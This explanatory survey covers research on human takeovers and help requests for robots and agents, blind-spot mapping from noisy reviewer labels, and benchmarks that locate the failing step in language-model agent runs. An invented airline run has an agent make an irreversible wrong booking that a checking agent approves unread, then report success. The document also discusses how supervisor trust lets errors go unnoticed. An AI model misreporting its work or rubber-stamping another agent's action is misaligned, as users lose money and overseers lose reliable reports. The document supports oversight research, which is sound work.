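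In 2021, Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain imitation. Two earlier agent-gated methods, LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger, succeeded in 48 and 24. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49. But people also supplied more data under ThriftyDAgger, about 44 actions per successful training run compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, which may explain part of the difference. The two methods were closer on a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

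Ten participants then supervised three simulated robots at once. With the agent-gated methods, they played a memory card game and paused it whenever a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots the whole time and did not play the game.

| Average per session | Takeovers | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
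| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots achieved 80% more with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best methods, although the ten participants spent only about half of each session controlling a robot. This is a strong result for so few participants, but it concerns robots getting stuck on a task with a clear goal. A robot that reached the goal in an unacceptable way would have counted as a success.

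### Learning when help is useful

ThriftyDAgger has a robot ask for help when it is likely to fail, whether or not a person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead trained a robot to ask when help was likely to improve the outcome. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain by itself, and a remote supervisor can get it moving again by placing a waypoint on its map.

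The training data came from 134 simulated runs through tunnel-like environments. The program learned when to ask for help, and also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. It received a large reward if it asked and the help led the robot to explore new areas, and a penalty if the help achieved nothing. When nobody answered, it received a small reward if the robot stayed stuck and a small penalty if the robot got moving by itself.

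Jiang and colleagues compared this with three other policies. A simple rule asked for help when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. A second policy applied fixed cutoffs to the two predictions, and a third, LinUCB, was a bandit algorithm that took the current situation into account. The comparison used simulated supervisors, modelled on 27 real people and divided into novices and experts:

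| Simulated supervisor | Policy | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Simple rule | 199 | 71 |
| Expert | Fixed cutoffs | 219 | 44 |
| Expert | LinUCB | 224 | 39 |
| Expert | Learned requests | 232 | 29 |
| Novice | Simple rule | 190 | 101 |
| Novice | Fixed cutoffs | 205 | 64 |
| Novice | LinUCB | 206 | 57 |
| Novice | Learned requests | 217 | 41 |

The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without human help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so the gains didn't come only from cases where it would have recovered anyway. Few studies of takeovers include this check.

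In a physical study, 20 participants each spent three ten-minute sessions supervising a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking objects it had detected. On average, the robot explored 569 m² with no alerts, 596 m² when the simple rule sent alerts and 678 m² when a learned policy sent them. The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the rule (10.7 compared with 17.0), and a larger share of them led to useful help (63% compared with 47%). Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned policy. Trust barely differed between conditions, and the difference in recovery time wasn't statistically significant. Most participants were novices, so the results for experts come from simulation.

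Participants said they mainly stepped in when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already covered. This fits *Q-OIL*'s finding that people react to a lack of progress. Both human interventions and learned requests may therefore be good at catching a stuck agent but much worse at catching one that is making smooth progress in the wrong way, such as a car that drives steadily past an ambulance.

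An agent that learns from past helpfulness may also stop asking in the kinds of situations where supervisors often give wrong answers, as the assistant in Michigan did about the school bus. It would then keep making the error.

### Takeovers on current robot models

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers still improve them with takeovers, much as Kelly and colleagues did. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to fold laundry. An operator watched it fold real clothes, took over when it went wrong, guided the fabric back to a workable state and returned control to the model. After each round, the team added the corrections to the training data and continued training.

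The finished model folded shirts, skirts, trousers and towels in 92.5% of trials, compared with 76.3% for an established model called π0. The two models also differed in design and earlier training, so it's unclear how much the corrections contributed. Su and colleagues suggest using the intervention rate to judge whether a policy needs more corrections.

Other systems make corrections easier to give. In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), people draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft movement, which the robot's own policy refines. After two or three rounds of retraining on the corrected runs, the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 across three tasks for one policy, and from 2.60 to 0.47 across three policies on a task with bread and a toaster. Success rates also rose. The researchers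 filtered out successful runs with hesitant or roundabout movements because training on them made the robot jerkier.

A correction is more useful if the person explains it. In Bahety, Peri and colleagues' *OOPSIERECOVER* (2026), the operator takes over and gives a reason, such as that a mug must stay upright. A vision-language model turns this rule into a small program that determines when the rule applies and measures how badly a movement breaks it. The program must score the steps before the takeover, which serve as examples of the failure, as worse than the person's correction. The robot's policy stays unchanged, but when the rule applies, the system picks the candidate movement that breaks it least.

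On a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, this method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger-style retraining reached 28% with at least as many. Bahety and colleagues also tested a rule about not hitting a steam handle, which had been learned from one correction. They steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the program detected the problem and prevented the collision every time. Every trial was heading for a collision, so the test couldn't measure how often the program raises false alarms. A reviewer could use such a program to search old recordings for the same error, provided the error concerns visible positions and shapes.

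When the policy is a readable program, a person can sometimes correct it with words alone. In Chen, Jain and colleagues' *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a language model writes the robot's code and a person comments on failures ("grasp the cup from the top"). The model then revises the code and saves the lesson for later tasks. In a study with six people, the average number of corrections on a second task fell from 4.67 to 0.83 when the system could use lessons from the first.

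Chen and colleagues also tested whether a vision-language model could replace the person. In ten attempts at each of eight tasks, the robot succeeded 65 times after human corrections and 30 times after the model's corrections. Both kinds of correction worked equally well on two simple pick-and-place tasks, and human corrections worked better on the other six.

In *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents studied a simulated robot's failed runs and looked for the moment where each went wrong. They then wrote programs that could complete the task from there and used the results to retrain the robot. Its success rate rose from 79.4% to 87.8% on one set of tasks, from 80.4% to 90.6% on another, and from 0% to 30% on three hard kitchen tasks. On the first two sets, retraining on the robot's own successes raised the rate to only 81.4% and 85.2%.

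This method could save a lot of human work wherever a program can check success and restore an earlier situation. It is less suited to finding errors the check doesn't cover, because the agents repaired only failed runs, and the successful ones went into the training data as good examples. If a run reached its goal by breaking a rule, as many of the customer-service runs did in Cao and colleagues' study, the method could reinforce the violation.

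### When the intervention rate falls

A falling intervention rate often means that the policy is improving, but the rate also depends on who is supervising. Zou and colleagues gave first-time and experienced users the same version of a robot, and the experienced users intervened less because they could anticipate problems. If one operator supervises every round of training, part of any decline may come from the operator gaining experience.

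An agent that decides when to ask for help may ask rarely because it fails to detect trouble. In Hoque and colleagues' ring task, the version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty measure asked for the least help after training, averaging 0.33 takeovers per successful run. With a person available, it succeeded in only 12 of 20 attempts, while the full version averaged 1.35 takeovers per successful run and succeeded in all 20. These averages exclude failed runs, where missing requests matter most. Takeovers can also be fewer but longer, so a team should report the time people spend in control as well as the number of takeovers.

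The most serious problem is that trust can reduce the rate without any improvement in the policy. In this invented example, an updated car makes exactly as many errors as the old one, at most one per trip, but its supervisors have come to trust it:

| Per 1,000 trips | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that lead to a takeover | 32 | 12 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 8 | 3 |
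| All takeovers | 40 | 15 |
| Errors that nobody stops | 8 | 28 |

The intervention rate has fallen by more than 60%, while the number of errors that nobody stops has more than tripled. A team can detect this by having the same people supervise both versions in random order, without knowing which is which. It can also review recordings of trips on which nobody stepped in. In this example, a random sample of 300 such trips from each version would contain two or three errors for the old version and eight or nine for the new one.

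## Combining noisy judgements into a map of blind spots

After a few rounds of review, a team has thousands of judgements about particular moments. Some contradict each other, and none covers the situations the agent has yet to meet. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn such judgements into a map of the agent's blind spots, extending a method the group published in 2018. The map gives the probability of a blind spot in every situation as the agent perceives it, so the agent can ask for help where that probability is high.

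### A formal definition

Let o be an observation, meaning everything the agent perceives at one moment, and let π(o) be the action its policy chooses. Let A(s, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real state s, and 0 if it is acceptable. The observation o is a blind spot if:

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that the agent perceives as o

By this definition, "large white vehicle" is a blind spot for the car because some of those vehicles are ambulances, even if driving on is right 999 times out of 1,000. Counting every blind spot regardless of how often the agent errs is cautious, but a car that asks for help at each one might ask 999 unnecessary questions for every useful one.

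### Two kinds of noise

Suppose a reviewer correctly accepts the car's decision to drive on near 100 white vans and correctly rejects it near one ambulance. The car perceives all 101 vehicles as the same thing, so the reviewer's answers look contradictory in its data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this *state representation noise*. One "unacceptable" label proves that the observation is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe, because the next white vehicle may be an ambulance.

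*Action mismatch noise* comes from demonstrations. The program compares the person's action with the one the policy would have chosen and labels the policy's action "unacceptable" if they differ. If the person moves to the left lane where the car would have stayed in the middle, both choices may be fine, but the program still labels the car's choice unacceptable. Harmless differences like this add false blind spots to a map that already misses real ones because some states look alike.

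### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote would label the white vehicles safe by 100 to 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use an algorithm from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which was developed to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records, even when nobody knows the true answers. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to such models a milestone.

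The team needs to estimate which observations are blind spots and how often a label reveals one, but each estimate depends on the other. The algorithm starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations until the estimates stop changing much.

Let b be the current probability that a given observation is a blind spot. At the start, b is the share of that observation's labels that are "unacceptable". The two steps are:

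1. *M step.* Estimate α, the overall share of blind spots, as the average of b over all observations. Estimate r, the chance that a label on a blind spot is "unacceptable", by counting the "unacceptable" labels on every observation and dividing by the count of all labels, with each observation weighted by its b. Estimate q, the same chance for safe observations, using 1 − b as the weight.
2. *E step.* Recalculate b for every observation. If it has u "unacceptable" and g "acceptable" labels, then:

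b = α rᵘ (1 − r)ᵍ / [α rᵘ (1 − r)ᵍ + (1 − α) qᵘ (1 − q)ᵍ]

When the oracle judges the agent's own actions, a safe observation should never receive an "unacceptable" label, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix q at 0. Any observation with even one "unacceptable" label then gets b = 1, and the algorithm only has to estimate how likely each of the others is to be a blind spot.

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 observations with five labels each. The label "unacceptable" appears once on 71 observations, twice on 62, three times on 27 and four times on 6, for a total of 300 such labels on 166 observations.

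| Round | Share of blind spots (α) | Chance that a label reveals one (r) | Chance that five good labels hide a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 44% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 3.1% |
| Final | 20% | 30% | 4.0% |

The last number is easy to check. With a prior of 0.2 and a 0.3 chance that each label reveals a blind spot, five good labels leave a probability of:

0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) = 0.034 / 0.834 ≈ 4%

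Nine good labels would bring it down to 1%. A majority vote would have found only 33 of about 200 blind spots, the observations with three or more "unacceptable" labels.

This estimate is weak because r is an average over all blind spots. Only one white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, so for that blind spot r is 0.001. Five good labels then leave the probability at 19.9%, and it would take almost 1,800 to reach 4%. The algorithm uses the average r, so it would report 4% after five. Rare blind spots are therefore the most likely to be missed, which is another reason to look for them using outside records such as siren audio. The formula also treats labels as independent, but labels from a single encounter are not.

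With demonstrations, q is above 0, so a single mismatch does not prove that an observation is a blind spot. Suppose the prior is again 0.2, and mismatches make up 10% of the labels on safe observations and 40% of those on blind spots. If one of five labels is a mismatch, the chance of a blind spot is 16%. It rises to 54% with two mismatches and 88% with three.

### What changes with several human reviewers

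Ramakrishnan and colleagues use one set of error rates for all labels. A team with several reviewers can return to the original method and estimate separate rates for each person, so that careless reviewers count for less. *VGGSounder* (2025) did this for labels on sounds and videos. It also used a trusted subset, with five independent annotations per item, to set some answers in advance and to make a first estimate of each annotator's error rates. A team reviewing an agent could use planted errors in the same way.

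In a test with simulated annotators, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Reviewers short of time also err in this direction, as the online workers in the maze experiment did.

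People also break the rule that safe observations never receive an "unacceptable" label. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable actions, a safe observation with 50 labels has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection, which the constrained algorithm would treat as proof of a blind spot. The team can either have a second person check every rejection or let the algorithm estimate q. Neither version of the algorithm can correct a mistake that all the reviewers share, because both rely only on the reviewers' answers.

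### From labels to a map

To extend the procedure to observations that nobody has labelled, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a *random forest*, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It learns to predict from the agent's own features whether an observation is a blind spot, giving more weight to labels to which Dawid–Skene assigns higher confidence.

This only works if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. A car may be unable to recognise ambulances, but if most of them are large and white, the classifier can use size and colour to roughly identify the blind spot. If ambulances looked like every other vehicle, the map would have to flag all traffic or none of it.

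A second difficulty is that blind spots are usually rare. If 20 observations in 1,000 are blind spots, a classifier that labels every observation safe is 98% accurate but finds none of them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore *oversample*, repeating the rare cases in the training data until the two groups are the same size. In this example, each blind spot would appear 49 times.

Oversampling makes the classifier overestimate how common blind spots are, so a last step corrects for it. The researchers hold back 30% of the data and choose a probability threshold at which the share of held-back observations flagged as blind spots matches Dawid–Skene's estimate of α. Once running, the agent asks for help whenever the classifier's probability is above this threshold.

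The threshold gives roughly equal weight to a missed error and an unnecessary question. A team should set it lower where errors are much worse than questions, as with ambulances.

### Results in two games

The experiments used a program as the oracle instead of people, and it answered instantly and made no errors. Its strict version accepted only the best action, while its lenient version rejected only the worst 5% of possible mistakes in one game and the worst 30% in the other.

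In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trained in a version where all fruit was good. The test version added bad fruit on the right side of the screen. The agent lost 100 points for being directly under bad fruit, but couldn't tell it from good fruit. In Flappy Bird, the agent learned to fly a bird high and swoop down through gaps between pipes. The test version had copper pipes, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near them, but couldn't tell what a pipe was made of.

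Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared several ways of collecting labels:

- *Random states*: the program placed the agent in randomly chosen situations and judged its action.
- *Corrections*: the oracle watched the agent play, and stopped and redirected it at each unacceptable action.
- *Demonstrations*: the oracle played, and every difference from the agent's choice counted as "unacceptable".
- *Reviewed demonstrations*: the oracle played, then judged each of those differences and cleared the harmless ones.

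The table shows how well the resulting maps identified blind spots among unlabelled observations in Catcher. The F1-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both P and R are high.

| Labels from | F1, strict oracle | F1, lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |

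Labels on random states worked far better than any labels a person could naturally give while playing or watching. Even with a perfect oracle, labels from complete runs left large parts of the map wrong, because each method covers only some situations. An expert player stays away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain almost no examples of situations near it. Corrections include situations closer to the fruit, but the oracle steers the agent away before it gets there.

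In Flappy Bird, the researchers then let the agent play with its map and ask the lenient oracle for the best action whenever it reached a suspected blind spot:

| Agent | Average reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |
| Map from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Map from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |

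With the map from corrections, the agent avoided more than half of the loss while asking for help on about one step in seven. This is useful, but the agent's reward was still far below that of an agent that always asks. The bottom row is surprising because reviewing the demonstrations removed false labels, yet the agent did worse than if it had never asked for help.

This happened because of labels from the start of the demonstrations, where the oracle flew low and the agent would have flown high. Without a review, these differences were falsely labelled as blind spots, so the agent asked for help early and the oracle's answers kept it low, which happened to keep it out of danger. The lenient oracle judged that flying high was still acceptable there. The agent therefore stopped asking, flew high, and reached the dangerous area near the copper pipes, which no demonstration had entered and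 where its map had no data. With a strict oracle, which also rejected those early differences, reviewed demonstrations scored −151, close to the −147 for corrections.

Checking labels is still worthwhile, but a label only helps with situations the agent gets into, and a careful driver's trips don't contain those situations.

### Filling the gaps

One remedy is to combine methods. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues added corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations, the agent's reward rose in both games.

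Another approach is to extend each "unacceptable" label forwards in time. From the recorded runs, the program estimates which observation usually follows each action. If the oracle stopped the agent, the program works out where the agent would have gone over the next few steps and marks those observations as well. In Catcher, this did about as well as letting the agent run into danger and labelling what happened. On a road, letting that happen would be too dangerous. The method can mark safe observations by mistake, which makes the agent somewhat more cautious. Teams that already have recordings of errors nobody stopped can label those directly.

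In Catcher, Dawid–Skene's accuracy rose from 48% to 93% when the researchers replaced the expert demonstrator with an imperfect one, an oracle that chose at random among acceptable actions. With the expert, some safe observations had no mismatches and others had several, and the algorithm separated those two groups instead of separating safe observations from blind spots. The oracle's more varied demonstrations made the safe observations look alike.

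But the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the threshold was too high and the agent asked about 15% of the time instead of 29%. Using a third of the label budget for expert demonstrations, to estimate α, and the rest for varied ones worked much better than using varied ones alone. A team that checked only its map's accuracy would have picked the wrong version, so it is worth testing how the agent behaves with the map.

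All of this evidence comes from two small games, and some of the comparisons used 50,000 labels. The 2020 paper leaves tests with people to future work, and predicts smaller samples, delayed reactions and more noise. The procedure also treats an action as acceptable whenever the oracle doesn't object to it. This is risky with human supervisors, who may stay silent only because they trust the agent.

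### When the helper has blind spots too

In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that a helper knows better than the agent asking for help. In their driving example, a car has trained in a simulator with lorries but no ambulances, while a person has driven in places with ambulances but no lorries, so each is dangerous in situations that the other handles well.

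In this version, the car's sensors detect ambulances, but the car has learned to ignore them because they never mattered in training. The method first finds out what the person pays attention to by training a simple statistical model to predict the person's actions from all the sensor data. The program then drops each feature that adds nothing to those the car already uses. If "ambulance in the next lane" remains, the car has been ignoring something important.

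Next, the program assigns labels to both drivers:

| Where | What the program finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Actions differ, and an ignored feature is present | Blind spot of the car |
| Demonstration | Actions differ, with no ignored feature present | Random error by the person |
| Simulator | The person's predicted action is much worse than the car's | Blind spot of the person |

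The two datasets can be very different in size, so counting labels would give a misleading picture of how common each problem is. The program solves for the real shares instead. Let α_c, α_p and α_n be the shares of situations that are blind spots of the car, blind spots of the person, and neither. The method assumes that they add up to 1, and that:

share of the person's blind spots in the simulator = α_p / (α_p + α_n)

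share of the car's blind spots in the demonstrations = α_c / (α_c + α_n)

If these shares are 20% and 10%, for example, then α_p = 18%, α_c = 8% and α_n = 73%. The program resamples the data to match these proportions and trains a separate classifier for each driver. In each situation, the driver with the lower probability of a blind spot takes control, and the car keeps control if the probabilities are equal.

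In a simulated three-lane motorway and a version of Catcher, this method came close to the best possible way of dividing control between the person and the agent. Selecting features was essential because the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. A version that kept all the features learned to treat red trees as a sign of danger and gave the person control the whole time. When the researchers added random mistakes to the person's driving, the method beat the supposedly optimal way of dividing control, which they had trained on a person who made no mistakes.

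The "person" in these experiments was also a trained policy. The equations leave out situations in which both the car and the person have a blind spot. If the car's probability of a blind spot is 60% and the person's is 50%, the rule gives control to the person, who is as likely as not to get it wrong. For cases like the school bus in Austin, where the human helper was wrong, a real system needs another option, such as staying stopped until somebody has checked.

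Later research has examined when and how people should be involved. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024) found that querying an oracle could significantly improve what a system learned, even when the answers might be misleading, but that there was a trade-off between the number of queries and the accuracy of the learned policy. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes that the amount of human involvement is hard to interpret without measuring what the agent can do alone. For example, an agent that hands over half its decisions may still keep the ones it is likely to get wrong.

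An agent can also share a decision with a person instead of handing it over completely. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI agent reduces the available actions to a shortlist and a person picks from it. The system improved people's decisions in an experiment with 1,600 participants and 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game. However, a shortlist is risky when the agent has blind spots. A car that doesn't detect an ambulance may leave "pull over" off the list, and then the person can't choose it.

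### Finding the cause

A map of blind spots shows where an agent errs but not why, because under the formal definition an observation is a blind spot whether the agent lacks the information it needs or has it and still chooses badly.

The Generative Error Model (GEM), a Bayesian model from 2021, is designed to infer from the behavior of an agent or a person whether errors come from missing information or from any other cause, including noise in carrying out an action and systematic mistakes in the policy. Missing information calls for better perception, while the other errors call for better training or, for people, help with paying attention. In tests, GEM recovered the blind spots of both reinforcement learning agents and human users.

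An invented example shows how behaviour can reveal the cause of an error. Suppose a car failed to pull over for an ambulance, either because it can't recognise ambulances or because it misjudges the space at the roadside, and the two causes seem equally likely. The team then finds three more encounters, all with plenty of space, and the car drove on in every one. If a car that can't recognise ambulances drives on about 95% of the time, the probability of three failures out of three is 0.95³ = 0.86. If a car that misjudges space drives on only 30% of the time when there is plenty, the probability is 0.3³ = 0.03. The chance that the car can't recognise ambulances is now 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.03), or about 97%. The team would have learned very little from three more failures on narrow roads, because either cause would make failure likely there.

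Contradictory answers can also show which information is missing. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that delivers packages on a campus and needs human involvement at doors and road crossings. Suppose a person approves half of the robot's requests to open a closed door and refuses the rest. The answers look random if the robot registers only that the door is closed. Once it takes the door's size into account, it can predict that the person will approve requests to open light doors and refuse requests to open heavy ones.

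Their algorithm looks for a situation in which the robot has had at least 30 answers and still can't predict the next one. It then searches the robot's unused sensor data for the feature that correlates most strongly with the answers, and adds that feature if it improves predictions on held-out data enough. With varied routes, the robot learned to choose the right level of human involvement in nearly every situation, while a robot that couldn't add features barely improved. On a fixed route, the robot used only one road crossing, so its data never varied enough to show which features mattered there.

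The human feedback was simulated here too, with 5% of the answers chosen at random. Real reviewers may give inconsistent answers because they have different standards, and a team should rule that out before changing the agent's inputs. The algorithm also chooses only among data the robot already collects, so it could identify a camera reading that the robot ignores, but not the need for a microphone that isn't installed.

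### Choosing the repair

The team can make the choice by working through a few checks in order. The first is whether the agent's raw input contains any information that distinguishes ambulances from white vans. The team can test this by training a separate classifier on recorded input from known examples of each. If the classifier can tell them apart, the input contains that information. Otherwise the information is probably missing, although the classifier could also fail because it had too few examples.

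If the information is available, the team checks whether the policy uses it by comparing the car's actions in scenes that differ only in whether the other vehicle is an ambulance. If the actions are identical, the policy does not use the difference. If they differ but are still unacceptable, the policy responds to the ambulance but chooses a bad action.

| What the checks show | Probable fault | Repair |
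|---|---|---|
| Input is the same for ambulances and vans | Missing input | Add a sensor or feature, then retrain; hand over until then |
| Input differs, but the car acts the same | Feature ignored in training | Train on scenes where it matters |
| Car acts differently, but wrongly | Poor decision rule or wrong reward | Correct the reward or add corrections, then retrain |
| Car chooses well but moves badly | Fault in execution | Repair or recalibrate the controls |

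Retraining on corrections works for the second and third rows, but in the first it would only teach the car a different way to treat vans and ambulances alike. *Physical AI* (2026) lists similar checks for robots that fail after leaving a simulator. If a robot overshoots or slips, engineers can send the same commands to the simulator and the real machine and compare the responses. If failures cluster around unfamiliar objects or layouts, the remedy is to collect more data on them. It also warns that a simulator can count a result as a success when it would fail in reality, such as a part inserted to the right depth that wouldn't hold. More training won't fix this if the goal stays the same.

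When more training is the right repair, the team still has to decide what to train on. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that detects which features its demonstrations have left unclear and requests new ones aimed at those features. This should take less of a person's time than another batch of ordinary runs, but the robot can only request demonstrations for features it already represents.

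Handover is useful while a repair is under way, or when no repair is practical. It is worth the trouble if:

p × L × (1 − h) > c

Here p is the share of flagged situations in which the agent would err, L is the loss from the error, h is the chance that the person makes the same error, and c is the cost of asking. The formula leaves out the further loss from wrong answers in harmless situations.

The car loses 46 points by driving on past an ambulance. If the person errs 10% of the time and the car asks about every large white vehicle, the left side is 0.001 × 46 × 0.9 = 0.04 points, so almost any burden on the person would outweigh the benefit of asking. Suppose the developers add a cheap microphone that often mistakes other noises for sirens, so that only half of the vehicles it flags are ambulances. The microphone isn't accurate enough for the car to pull over on its signal alone, but it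 raises p from 0.001 to 0.5 and the value of asking to about 21 points, which easily justifies interrupting a person.

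## Marking the step where a language-model agent went wrong

A language-model agent leaves a written record of its run, called a trajectory, that includes every tool call, every result and often its reasoning. When a run fails, a reviewer can read the trajectory and identify the step where the agent went wrong. That step is the *marked step*, though papers also use other names, such as the critical step or the root cause.

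A reviewer can go back and check anything in an agent's run, unlike someone watching a car. But some runs have hundreds of steps, and the mistake may come long before anything looks wrong. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*, with an average of 156 steps. Half of the marked steps came 48 or more steps before the end.

### Which mistake to mark

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move their flight to 5 May for a fee of no more than $100. This invented run goes wrong in several places:

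| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the booking |
| 2 | It reserves a seat for 6 May, the wrong day |
| 3 | It notices the date, releases the seat at no cost, and finds two flights on 5 May: 7 a.m. with a $140 fee and 10 a.m. with a $60 fee |
| 4 | It notes that the 7 a.m. flight has the $60 fee |
| 5 | A second agent, whose job is to check fees, approves the change without opening the search results |
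| 6 | The first agent books the 7 a.m. flight, which nobody can undo |
| 7 | It reports success |

The agent made its first mistake at step 2 but repaired it, so correcting that step would not have saved the run. The earliest step whose correction would have saved it is step 4, where the agent mixed up the fees. Someone could also argue for step 5, because the second agent was there to catch such errors, or for step 6, because the customer's money was safe until then.

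Benchmarks of failed runs differ in which step they mark as the error. In Who&When, an early benchmark from 2025, reviewers mark the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In Traverse, introduced in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reviewers mark the first mistake. TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for coding agents, and *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing.

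| Benchmark | Runs | What reviewers mark | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Earliest error whose correction would have saved the run | 4 |
| Traverse | 1,423 | First mistake, even if the agent later recovers | 2 |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Earliest error that mattered and that nobody repaired | 4 |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Point at which failure becomes inevitable | 5 |
| CodeTracer | About 3,300 | Start of each chain of errors leading to the failed test | 4 |
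| CUADebug | 204 | Earliest step that introduces the error behind the failure | 4 |

Under the Who&When definition, as restated in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer imagines keeping all earlier steps, replacing one action with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run go correctly. Read literally, this is loose enough to allow step 2 as well, since the run would succeed if everything from step 2 onwards went right. Qi and colleagues therefore told their reviewers to skip mistakes that the agent later repaired.

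TraceElephant and LongRCA Bench have different rules for step 5. Under TraceElephant's rule, a run is still recoverable while a check is still to come, so reviewers mark the check that missed the error. In LongRCA Bench, reviewers mark the step that introduced the error, though they can mention the missed check in their explanation.

Which step to mark depends on what the team wants to fix. The failed check is the most useful step for improving the checker, and the unrepaired error for explaining one failure. First mistakes are useful for finding errors in general, including those that did no lasting harm. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake, but a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Whichever definition a team uses, only a rerun can test whether the marked step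 caused the failure.

### How reviewers find the step

Reviewers usually practise before they start annotating. The 22 computer science students who annotated LongRCA Bench first practised on 100 runs, which helped the team work out how to navigate long records and note evidence.

Nearly all of these projects tell reviewers how the run ended, and some give them much more. Li and colleagues gave each reviewer a reference solution and access to the agent's computing environment to check doubtful cases. Each reviewer also handled every run on a given task, so they knew the task well and could compare agents' attempts.

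Reviewers also need to see both what each agent received and what it produced. If an agent searches for the wrong date, a reviewer who sees only its output can't tell whether it misread its instructions or received wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers could not reliably locate the failure from outputs alone.

Reviewers then typically work backwards from the visible failure, which in the flight example is a $140 charge. The booking at step 6 produced the charge, the approval at step 5 allowed the booking, and the approval relied on the note at step 4. Step 3 shows the correct fees, so reviewers stop at step 4. CodeTracer's instructions likewise tell reviewers to go back until the preceding steps contain no error, or none related to the failure.

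*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that search the web, adds a rule for tool results. Reviewers mark the search if it was bad, or the agent's misreading of the results if the search was reasonable. They could see the correct answer to each question but were told not to use it to justify their choice.

Reviewers also have to give evidence. The CUADebug form asks for it along with the step, the type of error, a better action and the reviewer's confidence. In one run, an agent making a line chart believed it had selected "Points and Lines", but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The reviewers marked step 21, where this happened, instead of the later step where a chart without lines appeared.

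A case from LongRCA Bench shows that choosing which step to mark as the error still takes judgement. An agent planning a trip with a $1,200 budget recorded five nightly prices as totals for two nights. In later steps it checked the budget and corrected a separate sum, but it kept the wrong prices. At the true prices, flights and lodging alone came to $1,230. The official answer is step 73, where the agent recorded the first of the five wrong prices, although it recorded the property it eventually chose at step 74. A reviewer who marked step 74 would have understood the failure but still been counted as disagreeing with the official answer.

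Step 73 may not even have been a mistake. The search results did not show whether the prices were per night, and Traverse's reviewers had to judge each step by the information the agent had at the time.

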